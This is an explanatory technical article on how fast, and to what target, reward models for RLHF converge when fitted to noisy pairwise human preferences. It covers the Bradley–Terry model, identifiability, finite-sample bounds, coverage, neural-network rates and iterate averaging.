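# How fast, and to what, reward models converge when fitted to noisy human preferences

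## How does fitting a reward model become a regression problem?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score for the response. Developers of language models fit this function to human judgements, then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Most of the judgements are comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response a person preferred. Picking the better of two responses is easier than writing an ideal one, so developers can collect many comparisons. The labels are noisy because people disagree with each other, make mistakes and change their minds.

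Statistical theorems about noisy observations describe what an estimate converges to, and how quickly, as observations accumulate. To apply them to reward models, we need to write the fitting problem as a regression, which is easy. Human preferences also need to meet the theorems' conditions, and it is much less clear whether they do.

### From one comparison to a loss

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, uses a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. The language model Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4, another language model, named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised the user to check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

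To turn this label into information about scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce labels. Write x for the prompt, A and B for the responses, and r(x, A) for the score of A. The Bradley–Terry model is the assumption that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the formula to Ernst Zermelo, who introduced it in 1929, and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. The gap between two scores is the log odds that a labeller will prefer one response to the other, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, also explains. A gap of 1.1 means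 odds of about three to one.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) gives one set of assumptions that leads to the logistic function. Every response has a fixed true utility. An annotator, drawn at random from a population, adds a personal bias to each utility and picks the response with the larger sum. If the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley–Terry formula. If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the Thurstone model. Each annotator is assumed to be perfectly consistent, so all the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. The paper notes that one can also put the randomness in the act of comparing. The formula is the same, but an important difference is that asking the same person twice can then yield new information.

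Assuming a standard logistic distribution also fixes the unit of the scores. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explicitly requires the distribution to have scale 1. If the annotators' biases were twice as spread out, the same differences in utility would produce score gaps half as large.

Fitting then means choosing scores under which the observed labels are probable. The logistic loss of a comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed label:

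loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)).

The loss is 0.69 when the gap is zero, 0.05 when the gap is 3 in the right direction, and 3.05 when it is 3 in the wrong direction. The empirical loss is the average over the collected comparisons, and the expected loss is the average over the distribution they come from. A fitted model's excess risk is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss in its model class.

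### Logistic regression on feature differences

The Bradley–Terry model originally gave each player one free score. That still works for public leaderboards of language models, where Sun and colleagues count 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. It fails for reward modelling because each response typically appears in a single comparison, so N responses come with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. With a free score for every response, the loss would keep falling as the winner's score went to infinity, and an unseen response would have no score.

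The remedy is to let responses share parameters. In the linear case the score is r(x, y) = θ·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is a list of features of the prompt and response and θ is a list of weights of the same length. The features usually come from the final hidden layer of a language model; Liu and colleagues give 4,096 of them for LLaMA 7B. Now subtract. The score gap is θ·z, where z = φ(x, A) − φ(x, B) is the feature difference, and

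P(A preferred to B) = σ(θ·z).

This is ordinary logistic regression with z as the input and no intercept. To build most real reward models, however, developers take a language model, replace its output layer with one that returns a single number, and train all the parameters. The loss stays the same, but the features change during training.

Subtracting one response's score from the other's cancels any quantity that depends only on the prompt and is added to both scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls two reward functions equivalent if they differ by such a quantity, and notes that equivalent functions give identical preference probabilities. Suppose one reward model scores two answers to a history question 2 and 1, and two answers to a coding question 5 and 4. Another gives the same history scores but −3 and −4 on the coding question. Comparisons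 within prompts cannot distinguish these models, because the score differences are the same. Only score differences within a prompt are identifiable, meaning that the distribution of the data determines them.

In the linear case, individual weights can also be undetermined. A feature such as prompt length has the same value for both responses, so its difference is always zero and its weight could be anything. Analysts set such undetermined values by convention. The InstructGPT developers, for example, shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which changed no predicted preference. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes a reward model as a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Sun and colleagues propose comparing responses to different prompts, which would put their scores on a common scale, though annotators would have to answer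 a stranger question.

### The gradient update

Let t be 1 if the annotator preferred A and 0 if the annotator preferred B, and let p = σ(θ·z) be the predicted probability. The logistic loss is then −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p). The derivative of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p)z. Substituting it, the loss has the derivative

−t(1 − p)z + (1 − t)pz = (p − t)z.

Stochastic gradient descent takes one comparison at a time and steps against this derivative:

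new θ = θ + γ(t − p)z.

The factor γ is the step size. The parameter moves by the step size times the prediction error times the feature difference.

To apply this update to the South African example, suppose the model uses two features, whether the answer is correct and its length in tens of words. GPT-4's answer is correct and about thirty words longer, so z = (1, 3). The weights start at (0.5, 0), and the step size is 0.1. The predicted probability is 0.62 and the label is 1, so the error is 0.38. The update moves the weights to about (0.54, 0.11) and raises the predicted probability to 0.71. The weight on length rises three times as much as the weight on correctness, although the annotator may not have cared about length. Only other comparisons, in which the correct answer is the shorter one, can undo that. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) studies how the distance between two responses'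 representations biases updates of this kind, and proposes a normalisation.

For a neural reward model, z becomes the difference between the gradients of the two scores, and the error factor stays the same. Rafailov and colleagues found the same factor in their method, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When they removed it, the language model could degenerate.

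The average step over all comparisons is zero where the mean of (t − p)z is zero, which is the condition for a minimum of the expected loss. Gradient descent on single comparisons is therefore a form of stochastic approximation, which solves an equation or minimises a loss by taking small steps that each use one noisy observation. Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro published the original method in 1951. How fast the steps converge depends heavily on the curvature, the second derivative of the expected loss at its minimum. In the linear case, this is the mean of p(1 − p)zzᵀ, a matrix with one row and column per feature. If the compared responses hardly differ in some direction, or the outcome is almost certain, the curvature is low and the labels provide little information about that direction.

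### What the classical theorems assume

A classical guarantee for regression bounds the distance between an estimate and its target. The bound holds with a stated probability and shrinks towards zero as the number of observations, n, grows. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) presents such a guarantee for reward models. It assumes that the reward is linear in known, fixed features, that the weights are bounded in size and sum to zero, and that the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model. The distance is the root-mean-square error of the score gaps over the pairs that annotators compared. Theorems of this kind rest on four assumptions.

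1. A fixed function gives the mean response: each pair has one probability that A wins, the same for the last comparison as for the first. Preference data break this through drift, a change over time in the preferences that generate the labels.
2. The model class contains that function, or approaches it as the class grows richer. Preference data break this when most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can reproduce a cycle.
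3. The errors, meaning the labels minus their true probabilities, are independent and have mean zero. Preference data break this when one annotator labels hundreds of comparisons and favours the longer answer in all of them.
4. The data cover the region of interest. Preference data break this when the language model, after training on the scores, writes responses unlike any that annotators compared.

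The first assumption can hold even when people disagree. If 60 per cent of a stable population prefers A, the mean response is fixed at 0.6. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) builds its theory on the probability that one response is preferred to another, because that probability exists whatever process generated the labels.

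The second assumption can fail. Ten responses to one prompt have 45 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only nine free parameters to fit them. A model class is well-specified if it contains the process that generated the data, and misspecified otherwise. Under misspecification, the natural target is the best-fitting reward, the function in the class with the lowest expected logistic loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists transitivity, a single scalar reward and independence across pairs among the Bradley–Terry assumptions, and describes violations as common in practice.

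Whether the errors have mean zero depends on the target. They do by definition if the target is the average label the population actually gives, but they may not if it is what the same people would choose after checking the facts. The errors can also fail to be independent. If a labeller ranks four responses and the developer splits the ranking into pairs, the six resulting comparisons all come from one person's reading of one prompt.

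More data does not always fix poor coverage, which occurs when the compared pairs provide little information about the score differences that matter later. Zhu and colleagues construct cases that satisfy all their conditions, so the fitted weights converge in the distance they use. In these cases, a policy that always picks the response with the highest fitted score still falls short of the best policy by at least 0.1 in expected reward, however large n is. Rarely compared responses have unreliable scores, and such a policy tends to pick responses whose scores are too high by chance.

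When preferences drift, the reward model no longer has a fixed target. Theorists then often instead bound the regret, which is the total loss of an online method minus that of the best fixed model chosen with hindsight.

### What converges, and what the average is an average of

"The reward model converges" can refer to its parameters or scores, its predicted probabilities, or its ranking of responses. One of these can be accurate while another is wrong. Multiplying every true score by ten keeps the ranking perfect but makes the probabilities badly overconfident. A model that predicts 0.49 when the true probability is 0.51 is nearly right about the probability but ranks that pair incorrectly. Scores are hardest to estimate when one response is almost always preferred, because a small change in probability then corresponds to a large change in the score gap. The gap changes by 0.70 between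 probabilities of 0.98 and 0.99, compared with 0.04 between 0.50 and 0.51.

Sun and colleagues first prove a bound on the error in the probabilities for neural networks on fixed features, then derive one on the error in score differences, which weakens as the probability nears 0 or 1. They also argue that choosing the best response requires only the ranking. This is true for picking one answer out of several, but not for a training method that adds scores up or weighs them against a penalty, because such a method depends on how far apart the scores are.

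Ranking accuracy also needs careful interpretation, because developers usually measure it against noisy labels. If every compared pair had a true score gap of 1, even the true reward function would match only 73 per cent of the labels.

Within a given model class, a fit can be imperfect because of sampling error or optimisation error. Sampling error is the distance between the minimiser of the empirical loss and the minimiser of the expected loss, and it shrinks with more comparisons. Optimisation error arises when the algorithm stops short of the empirical minimum, and more or better steps reduce it. Sun and colleagues give optimisation error a separate term, which must be small enough for their theorem to hold.

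Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that developers most commonly train reward models for a single pass over the data, to avoid overfitting. Each step then uses a fresh comparison, so the steps descend the expected loss directly, and the number of comparisons limits the number of steps.

Averaging is the usual way to reduce noise, and it can mean three things here. Averaging labels means combining several people's answers to the same comparison before fitting, which reduces noise in the data. Iterate averaging, or Polyak–Ruppert averaging, means reporting the mean of the parameters that stochastic gradient descent visited instead of the final ones. It reduces noise from the gradient steps and needs no extra labels. Averaging models means training several reward models and combining their scores or weights, which reduces the effect of differences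 between training runs. A theorem about the mean of one run's iterates therefore does not by itself justify merging separately trained networks.

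## How fast does the estimate converge when one reward function is true?

If the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly, the model class contains the true reward function, and the developer finds the exact minimum of the empirical loss, the only error left is sampling error. Statisticians call this fit the maximum likelihood estimate.

When one reward function is true, the error in the estimated score gaps usually shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. For a given n, the size of the error depends heavily on which pairs annotators compared and how one-sided the results were.

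### One pair, compared many times

Take two responses to one prompt, and let n independently drawn annotators compare them. Response A wins each comparison with probability p, so the true score gap is log(p/(1 − p)). The maximum likelihood estimate replaces p with the observed share of wins, whose variance is p(1 − p)/n. The derivative of the gap with respect to p is 1/(p(1 − p)). Multiplying the variance by the square of this derivative gives

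variance of the estimated gap ≈ 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

The table shows this formula's results for 1,000 comparisons. Its last column gives the number of comparisons needed to reduce the standard error of the gap to 0.1.

| Probability that A wins | True gap | Standard error of the probability | Standard error of the gap | Comparisons for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.063 | 400 |
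| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.014 | 0.073 | 533 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.009 | 0.105 | 1,111 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 10,101 |

As the pair becomes more lopsided, the estimate of the gap gets worse, even though the estimate of the probability gets better. At p = 0.99, response B wins about ten of the 1,000 comparisons, give or take three. If B wins seven, the estimated gap is 4.95, and if B wins thirteen, it is 4.33. A is clearly better, but the estimate of how much better depends on the few comparisons that B wins. With only 100 comparisons, there is a 37 per cent chance that B never wins, in which case the estimated gap is infinite.

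### From one gap to many weights

A linear reward model has d weights, one per feature. When n is much larger than d, the estimated weights are approximately normally distributed around the true ones, with covariance H⁻¹/n. H is the curvature, the mean of p(1 − p)zzᵀ over the compared pairs, where z is the feature difference. In large samples, no well-behaved estimator has a smaller covariance, so this one is a benchmark for methods that need less computation, such as stochastic gradient descent.

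Sun and colleagues conclude from the behaviour of lopsided pairs that annotators should compare responses with fairly similar rewards. This is good advice for measuring a single gap, but it needs qualifying for estimating weights. With one feature whose true weight is 1, a pair with feature difference z contributes z²p(1 − p) to the curvature, where p is the probability that the better response wins. The contribution is 0.20 at z = 1, peaks at 0.44 near z = 2.4, and falls to 0.17 at z = 5. The most informative pair is therefore one in which the better response wins about 92 per cent of the time. Comparing two nearly identical responses gives almost no information about the weight, even though each is about equally likely to win.

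The covariance also determines the excess risk. Near its minimum, the expected loss is roughly quadratic, so the excess risk is about half the squared weight error, weighted by H. Its average over datasets is about d/(2n), because H cancels the H⁻¹ in the covariance. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, the excess risk is about 0.02, while a model that predicts 0.5 for every pair has a loss of 0.69. The formula does not depend on the probability p, so in large samples lopsided pairs slow the convergence of the score gaps but not of the loss.

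### A guarantee for linear rewards

The normal approximation describes large samples and guarantees nothing at a particular n. Zhu and colleagues prove a bound for finite n. When the compared pairs cover every direction in which the weights can vary, it states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖θ̂ − θ*‖_Σ ≤ C √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ² n) ).

The estimated weights are θ̂ and the true weights are θ*. The matrix Σ is the average of zzᵀ over the compared pairs, so the left-hand side is the root-mean-square error of the score gaps over those pairs. C is a constant that does not depend on the problem, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. If the pairs leave some direction uncovered, Σ and the bound both need a small penalty term, whose size can be chosen so that the rate stays the same.

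The remaining symbol, γ, depends on the range of possible rewards. Suppose no feature vector is longer than L and no weight vector is longer than B. No score gap can then exceed 2LB, and

γ = 1 / (2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)).

This is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest possible gap. (The exponents are LB in the printed lemma but 2LB in its proof.) The factor 1/γ is 9.5 when the largest gap is 2, about 150 when it is 5, and about 22,000 when it is 10. Raising the largest gap from 2 to 5 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons needed for the same guarantee by about 250.

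The proof has three steps:

1. The curvature of the empirical loss is at least γΣ everywhere, because p(1 − p) is never below γ. A weight error of a given size must therefore raise the loss by a definite amount, apart from the effect of the slope at θ*.
2. The slope at θ* is an average of n terms, each a label error multiplied by a feature difference. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the label errors are independent and have mean zero, so they largely cancel. What remains is of order √(d/n), since each of the d directions contributes its own noise.
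3. The estimate minimises the empirical loss, so its loss cannot exceed the loss at θ*. The slope must then be large enough to offset the curvature, which limits the error to about (1/γ)√(d/n).

The second step of the proof relies on the model being well-specified. If the true probabilities differed from the model's, the label errors would not have mean zero at θ*.

The bound overstates how fast the error grows with the reward range. For a single pair with gap t, the standard error grows roughly like e^(t/2), while 1/γ grows like e^t. They differ because the proof combines the lowest possible curvature with a crude limit on the label noise, but a pair with a large gap has little noise as well as low curvature.

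The dependence on d and n is much tighter. Zhu and colleagues note that a standard lower-bound argument shows this rate is optimal. With 4,096 features, √(d/n) is 0.20 at 100,000 comparisons and 0.10 at 400,000. Because C is unspecified, these figures show how the error scales but are not error bars.

The same analysis covers rankings of several responses, assuming they follow the Plackett–Luce model. This model extends Bradley–Terry: the labeller picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on, each time with probability proportional to the exponential of the response's score. If developers split the rankings into pairs, as the InstructGPT team did, the fit still converges to the true weights at the rate √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. Fitting the rankings directly gives an estimate with smaller variance in large samples, so splitting loses some information even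 when the model is correct.

### Why accurate gaps can still lead to bad choices

The bound applies to the average error over the pairs that annotators compared, but a policy (a rule for choosing responses) may depend on other pairs. Zhu and colleagues illustrate the problem with one prompt, four responses and two relevant features, whose true weights are −1 and 0.1.

| Response | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
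|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against response 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1 | n − 1 against response 1, one against response 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one, against response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

Responses 1 and 2 have the same first feature, so comparing them provides information about the second weight only. Only the single comparison between responses 2 and 3 provides information about the first weight. Response 2 is worse than response 3, but it wins with probability 0.27. If it wins, the fitted first weight is positive, and response 1 or 2 gets the highest fitted score. Both have a reward at least 1 lower than response 4's. The probability that response 2 wins stays the same as n grows, so the expected shortfall never drops below 0.1.

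The error that the theorem bounds still shrinks as n grows. The first weight affects only one of the n compared pairs, so an error of 2 in that weight contributes 2/√n to the root-mean-square error, or 0.02 at n = 10,000.

A more cautious policy would help here, although more comparisons of responses 1 and 2 would not. The paper proposes taking all the weight vectors within the error bound and judging each policy by its cautious value, the lowest expected reward that any of these vectors gives it. In the example, this set contains the true weights with high probability, so the cautious value of response 1 is at most −0.9. The many comparisons of responses 1 and 2 give an accurate estimate of the second weight, so the cautious value of response 4 approaches 0.1. The cautious policy's shortfall is of order 1/√n.

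In general, the shortfall of the cautious policy is at most a constant times the error bound times a coverage factor Λ. This factor is large when the responses the best policy would choose lie in directions with few comparisons. The comparisons don't need to cover bad responses well. Because comparisons determine only score differences, Λ has to be measured relative to a reference. Suppose the only two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first weight cannot be learned from comparing them, so Λ would be unbounded without a reference. Subtracting the reference (1, 0) from both removes the problem, because the choice between them doesn't depend on that weight.

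A matching lower bound shows that no method can do much better. For more than six features, Λ of at least 2 and sufficiently large n, every method has a worst-case shortfall of at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). Raising Λ from 2 to 10 therefore requires 25 times as many comparisons to keep the same worst-case shortfall. The proof constructs d/3 prompts, each with three responses. For each prompt, one response appears in only a fraction 2/Λ² of the comparisons and is either slightly better or slightly worse than a well-studied alternative. If the difference in reward is of order Λ√(d/n), no method can reliably tell from the labels which case holds, so any method will choose wrongly on a sizeable share of prompts.

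The cautious policy is hard to compute exactly for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues see their result as a reason to use a common substitute, a penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the original one and therefore close to responses that the data cover.

### When every response has its own score

When there is a fixed set of N items, each with a free score, as on a leaderboard of language models, coverage can be described by a comparison graph, which has a point for each item and a line between any two items that annotators compared. If the graph is connected, meaning that a path of lines joins any two items, the preference probabilities of the compared pairs determine all the scores up to a common shift. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, the graph consists of isolated pairs, so only features shared between items can relate the scores in one pair to those in another.

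Even a connected graph may not give a finite estimate. Fang and colleagues cite Lester Ford's 1957 proof that the maximum likelihood estimate exists and is unique if and only if, for every way of splitting the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, once each. A has never lost, so raising its score always improves the fit, and the estimate is infinite. If C beats A instead, the estimate is finite, with all three scores equal.

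Perfectly consistent labels never give a finite estimate, because the top item never loses a comparison. Logistic regression on features has the same problem when some choice of weights predicts every observed label correctly. A penalty on large scores or a Bayesian prior makes the estimate finite.

The shape of the graph also affects accuracy. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) derives tight upper and lower bounds on the minimax error, which is the smallest error that any method can guarantee whatever the true scores are. The bounds depend on the graph through the eigenvalues of its Laplacian, which is the matrix Σ in the special case where each item has its own feature. The error is of order √(N/n) when measured over the compared pairs, as in the linear bound, but it can be much larger when measured over the scores themselves if the graph has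 bottlenecks, which show up as small non-zero eigenvalues.

An example with 100 items of equal true score and 9,900 comparisons shows how much this matters. If every pair is compared twice, the estimated gap between any two items has a standard error of about 0.2. If the items are instead arranged in a chain and each neighbouring pair is compared 100 times, the estimated gap between neighbours has the same standard error. But the estimated gap between the two ends of the chain is the sum of 99 estimated gaps, so its standard error is about 2.0, ten times larger, even though both designs have the same error on the pairs they compare.

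Proving convergence is harder when the number of items, N, grows with the data, because classical theory assumes a fixed number of parameters. Fang and colleagues survey results in which each pair of items enters the comparison graph independently with some probability. Gordon Simons and Yi-Ching Yao showed in 1999 that, when every pair is compared, even the largest error among the scores goes to zero as N grows. Later work reduced the required probability first to order (log N)³/N and then to order (log N)/N. A random graph needs a probability of that order just to be connected, so the condition cannot be weakened further. At that probability, the number of opponents per item grows only like log N.

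Confidence intervals also require asymptotic normality, meaning that the estimation error approaches a normal distribution with a known variance. Simons and Yao proved this for complete graphs too. Gao and colleagues proved it in 2023 for random graphs that are sparse up to logarithmic factors. For fixed graphs, Han and Xu gave the first such results for the Plackett–Luce model in 2025, provided that the number of comparisons per item doesn't vary too much. Fang and colleagues explain that, without a correction for bias, items with few comparisons can slow convergence for the rest.

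All these results use the Bradley–Terry formula, or a close relative, to infer the outcome of comparisons that nobody made. If A beats C 75 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, subtracting the two reward gaps under Bradley–Terry implies that A beats B two times in three. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) studies estimation without such a formula. In its noisy sorting model, the items have a true order, and the higher-ranked item wins with the same probability in every pair. Knowing that A and B both usually beat C then does not help determine which of them is better. Even with unlimited data, consistent estimation in this model is impossible for some connected graphs, including those in which a constant fraction of the items were never compared with each other. The same holds for the broader class of models that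 assume only strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, then A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C.

### What is known for neural networks

Most reward models are not linear in fixed features. Zhu and colleagues extend their bound to smooth nonlinear rewards, but the extended bound includes a term that depends on the second derivative of the reward with respect to the parameters. This term is zero for a linear reward. Otherwise it does not vanish as n grows, so the bound on the error does not go to zero. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to remove this term, but they show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss.

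Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, obtain a bound that does go to zero. They analyse a neural network that takes a fixed embedding of the prompt and response, a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and returns a score. They measure error by the expected log ratio of the true to the predicted probability, with the ratio capped so that one terrible prediction cannot make the average infinite. Without the cap, this is the excess risk relative to the true model. The bound is proportional to

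n^(−(1+α)β / ((1+α)β + d)) × (depth of the network) × log²n.

The number β measures the smoothness of the true reward function, roughly how many bounded derivatives it has. The number α, between 0 and 1, describes how rare lopsided pairs are. The share of pairs in which one of the responses wins with probability below t must be at most a constant times t^α.

The rate depends heavily on the embedding dimension d. With β = 2, α = 1 and d = 10, the bound shrinks like n^−0.29, ignoring logarithmic factors, and halving n^−0.29 takes about 11 times as many comparisons. With the same β and α but d = 4,096, the exponent is −1/1,025, and halving the power of n takes 2^1,025 times as many comparisons, a number with 309 digits. The theorem also requires the network's depth to grow at least like log n. At d = 4,096, the logarithmic factors grow faster than the power of n shrinks until the natural logarithm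 of n exceeds 3,000, so the bound increases over any realistic range of dataset sizes. The reward would need about 2,048 bounded derivatives to give a rate of 1/√n at this dimension with α = 1.

The theorem shows that the fit converges under its assumptions, but it cannot explain why a reward model would work with 100,000 comparisons. One possible explanation is that real embeddings vary in far fewer than 4,096 directions. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the features of meaningful text usually lie near a low-dimensional surface. But Sun and colleagues' rate depends on the full dimension, so it would not improve even if this were true.

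Converting the result to score gaps makes the rate slower, because the error in a probability scales with the square root of the bound. To get the error in the gap, that error is multiplied by the factor 1/(p(1 − p)) from the single-pair example, with p between the true and fitted probabilities. The conversion holds only on a large part of the embedding space, so it does not guarantee accuracy for every response.

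The assumptions exclude much of current practice. The embedding must stay fixed during training. In the full version of the paper, Sun and colleagues also require that every network weight lies between −1 and 1 and that only a limited number are non-zero, two conditions that ordinary training does not enforce.

The smoothness assumption rules out rewards that change sharply between neighbouring embeddings. Suppose two solutions to an arithmetic problem differ in one digit, and annotators strongly prefer the correct one. If the embedding places the two solutions very close together, a smooth function of the embedding cannot give them very different scores. Such a function also cannot represent a reward that depends on something missing from the embedding.

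When α is positive, the condition on lopsided pairs excludes datasets in which the outcome is certain for a fixed share of comparisons, such as those between a helpful answer and gibberish. Annotators agree almost unanimously on these pairs, and no finite difference in scores gives a probability of exactly 1.

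## What does averaging the iterates gain?

Computing the maximum likelihood estimate exactly usually takes many passes over the data. A single pass of stochastic gradient descent leaves some optimisation error, but averaging the iterates can make this error negligible in large samples, so that one pass is as accurate as the exact fit. The theorems in this section assume a linear reward and a stable stream of independent comparisons, and they require the step size to shrink as the amount of data grows.

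### The last iterate depends on the step size

Robbins and Monro's method converges if the step sizes γ₁, γ₂, … meet two conditions:

Σ γ_k = ∞ and Σ γ_k² < ∞.

The first condition lets the iterate travel any distance, so it cannot get stuck near a bad starting point. The second keeps the total variance of the noise finite, so the iterate eventually settles. Steps of c/k satisfy both conditions for any positive c, and so do steps of k^(−a) with 1/2 < a ≤ 1.

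The conditions guarantee convergence but not a good rate. To see the difference, return to a single pair of responses in which A wins 75 per cent of comparisons. The true gap is 1.10, and the only parameter θ is the estimated gap. After the k-th label t_k, the update is

θ_k = θ_(k−1) + γ_k (t_k − σ(θ_(k−1))).

The curvature h at the true gap is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The gradient's noise is the label minus 0.75, up to sign, so its variance v is also 0.1875, wherever the iterate is. The exact fit has variance 1/(0.1875n), or 5.33/n. *When Momentum Helps Polyak–Ruppert Averaging* (2026) uses almost the same example, with a penalty on large parameters.

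Write e_k for the error θ_k − 1.10 and ξ_k for the label noise t_k − 0.75. Near the true gap, the logistic function is almost a straight line with slope h, so

e_k ≈ (1 − γ_k h) e_(k−1) + γ_k ξ_k.

The variance of the error therefore shrinks by a factor of (1 − γ_k h)² at each step and grows by γ_k² v. With steps of c/k, suppose the variance settles to A/k for some constant A. Substituting this and keeping the terms of order 1/k² gives

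A = c²v / (2ch − 1).

This holds only if ch is above 1/2, which here means c above 2.67. A is smallest at c = 1/h = 5.33, where it equals v/h² = 5.33. This is the minimum because A ≥ v/h² is equivalent to (ch − 1)² ≥ 0.

| Step size | Variance of the last iterate, large n |
|---|---|
| 1/k | shrinks more slowly than 1/n |
| 3/k | 13.5/n |
| 5.33/k | 5.33/n |
| 10/k | 6.8/n |
| 50/k | 26.4/n |

At c = 1, the steps shrink too quickly for the iterate to approach the target at a useful rate. Step k multiplies the remaining initial error by (1 − h/k), so after n steps that error has decayed like n^(−0.19), and halving it takes about 40 times as many comparisons. Too large a c does less harm in the long run, but the first steps can be very large. Starting from zero with c = 10, the first label moves the estimated gap to 5 or −5.

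The best c is the inverse of the curvature, which depends on the unknown win probability. With several weights, the same c also has to suit all of them. Suppose a second feature differs in only one comparison in a hundred, so that its weight has a curvature of 0.001875. The best c for this weight is 533, but with that c the variance of the first weight is 268/n, fifty times the minimum. Bach (2013), in *Adaptivity of Averaged Stochastic Gradient Descent to Local Strong Convexity*, describes the same problem in general terms. Without averaging, steps of c/n with a large enough c give an excess risk of order 1/(μ²n), where μ is the lowest curvature in any direction. The optimal order is 1/(μn).

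### Why the average has a smaller error

Steps of k^(−a), with a between 1/2 and 1, shrink more slowly than c/k. The iterate forgets its starting point faster, but it also stays noisier. In the example, its variance is about n^(−a)/2, which for a = 0.6 and n = 10,000 is 0.0020, nearly four times that of the exact fit. Averaging removes this extra noise. To see why, rearrange the recursion for the error:

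h e_(k−1) ≈ ξ_k + (e_(k−1) − e_k)/γ_k.

Now average both sides over all n comparisons and divide by h:

average error ≈ (1/h) × mean of ξ_k + (1/(hn)) × Σ (e_(k−1) − e_k)/γ_k.

The first term is the difference between the observed share of wins and 0.75, divided by 0.1875. Its variance is v/(h²n) = 5.33/n, which is the same as the exact fit's and doesn't depend on the step size. The second term is a sum of differences between successive errors. These largely cancel, leaving a remainder of order n^(a/2 − 1), which becomes negligible relative to 1/√n as n grows if a is below 1.

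The derivation also replaced the logistic function with a straight line. The approximation error is proportional to the squared error of each iterate, and its average is of order n^(−a), which is negligible relative to 1/√n if a is above 1/2. The two requirements together give the range for a, and any a in that range gives a variance of 5.33/n without knowledge of the curvature.

The cancellation doesn't depend on a particular step-size schedule. *Clipped or Unclipped?* (2026) decomposes the average's error exactly in the linear case for any sequence of positive step sizes, although the leftover term vanishes only for suitable sequences.

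### The Polyak–Juditsky theorem

David Ruppert proposed averaging in 1988, and Boris Polyak and Anatoli Juditsky published the standard theorem in 1992. Let θ̄ be the average of n iterates and θ* the weights that minimise the expected loss. The theorem states that, in large samples,

√n (θ̄ − θ*) is approximately normal with mean zero and covariance H⁻¹SH⁻¹.

H is the curvature at θ*, and S is the covariance of the gradient of the loss on a single comparison, also at θ*. Statisticians call H⁻¹SH⁻¹ the sandwich covariance. For a linear reward model, S is the mean of (t − p)²zzᵀ, where p is the fitted probability at θ*. If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the mean of (t − p)² for a given pair is p(1 − p), so S equals H and the sandwich covariance reduces to H⁻¹. If it doesn't hold, S and H generally differ, and θ* is the weight vector of the best-fitting reward.

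*Lectures on optimization* (2026) proves the theorem for a quadratic loss, with steps of exactly k^(−a). *When Does Dynamic Preconditioning Preserve the Polyak-Ruppert CLT?* (An and Huo, 2026) gives the conditions for more general losses. The gradient noise must have bounded variance and a mean of zero given the past. The expected loss must curve upwards in every direction, and near the minimum its gradient must be linear up to an error proportional to the squared distance from the minimum. For a linear reward, bounded features and independent comparisons satisfy the noise conditions. The curvature condition fails if the reward includes a weight that comparisons cannot identify, such as one on prompt length.

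No choice of step size improves on this covariance in large samples, so better tuning can only make the remaining terms vanish sooner. *Statistical Inference for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) shows that the average's asymptotic variance never exceeds that of the last iterate with steps of c/k. When the gradient noise has finite variance and the model is well-specified, the average also attains the Cramér–Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of estimators based on the same data. Carter and Kuchibhotla (2025) point out in *Statistical Inference for Online Algorithms* that exactly minimising the empirical loss also gives the sandwich covariance.

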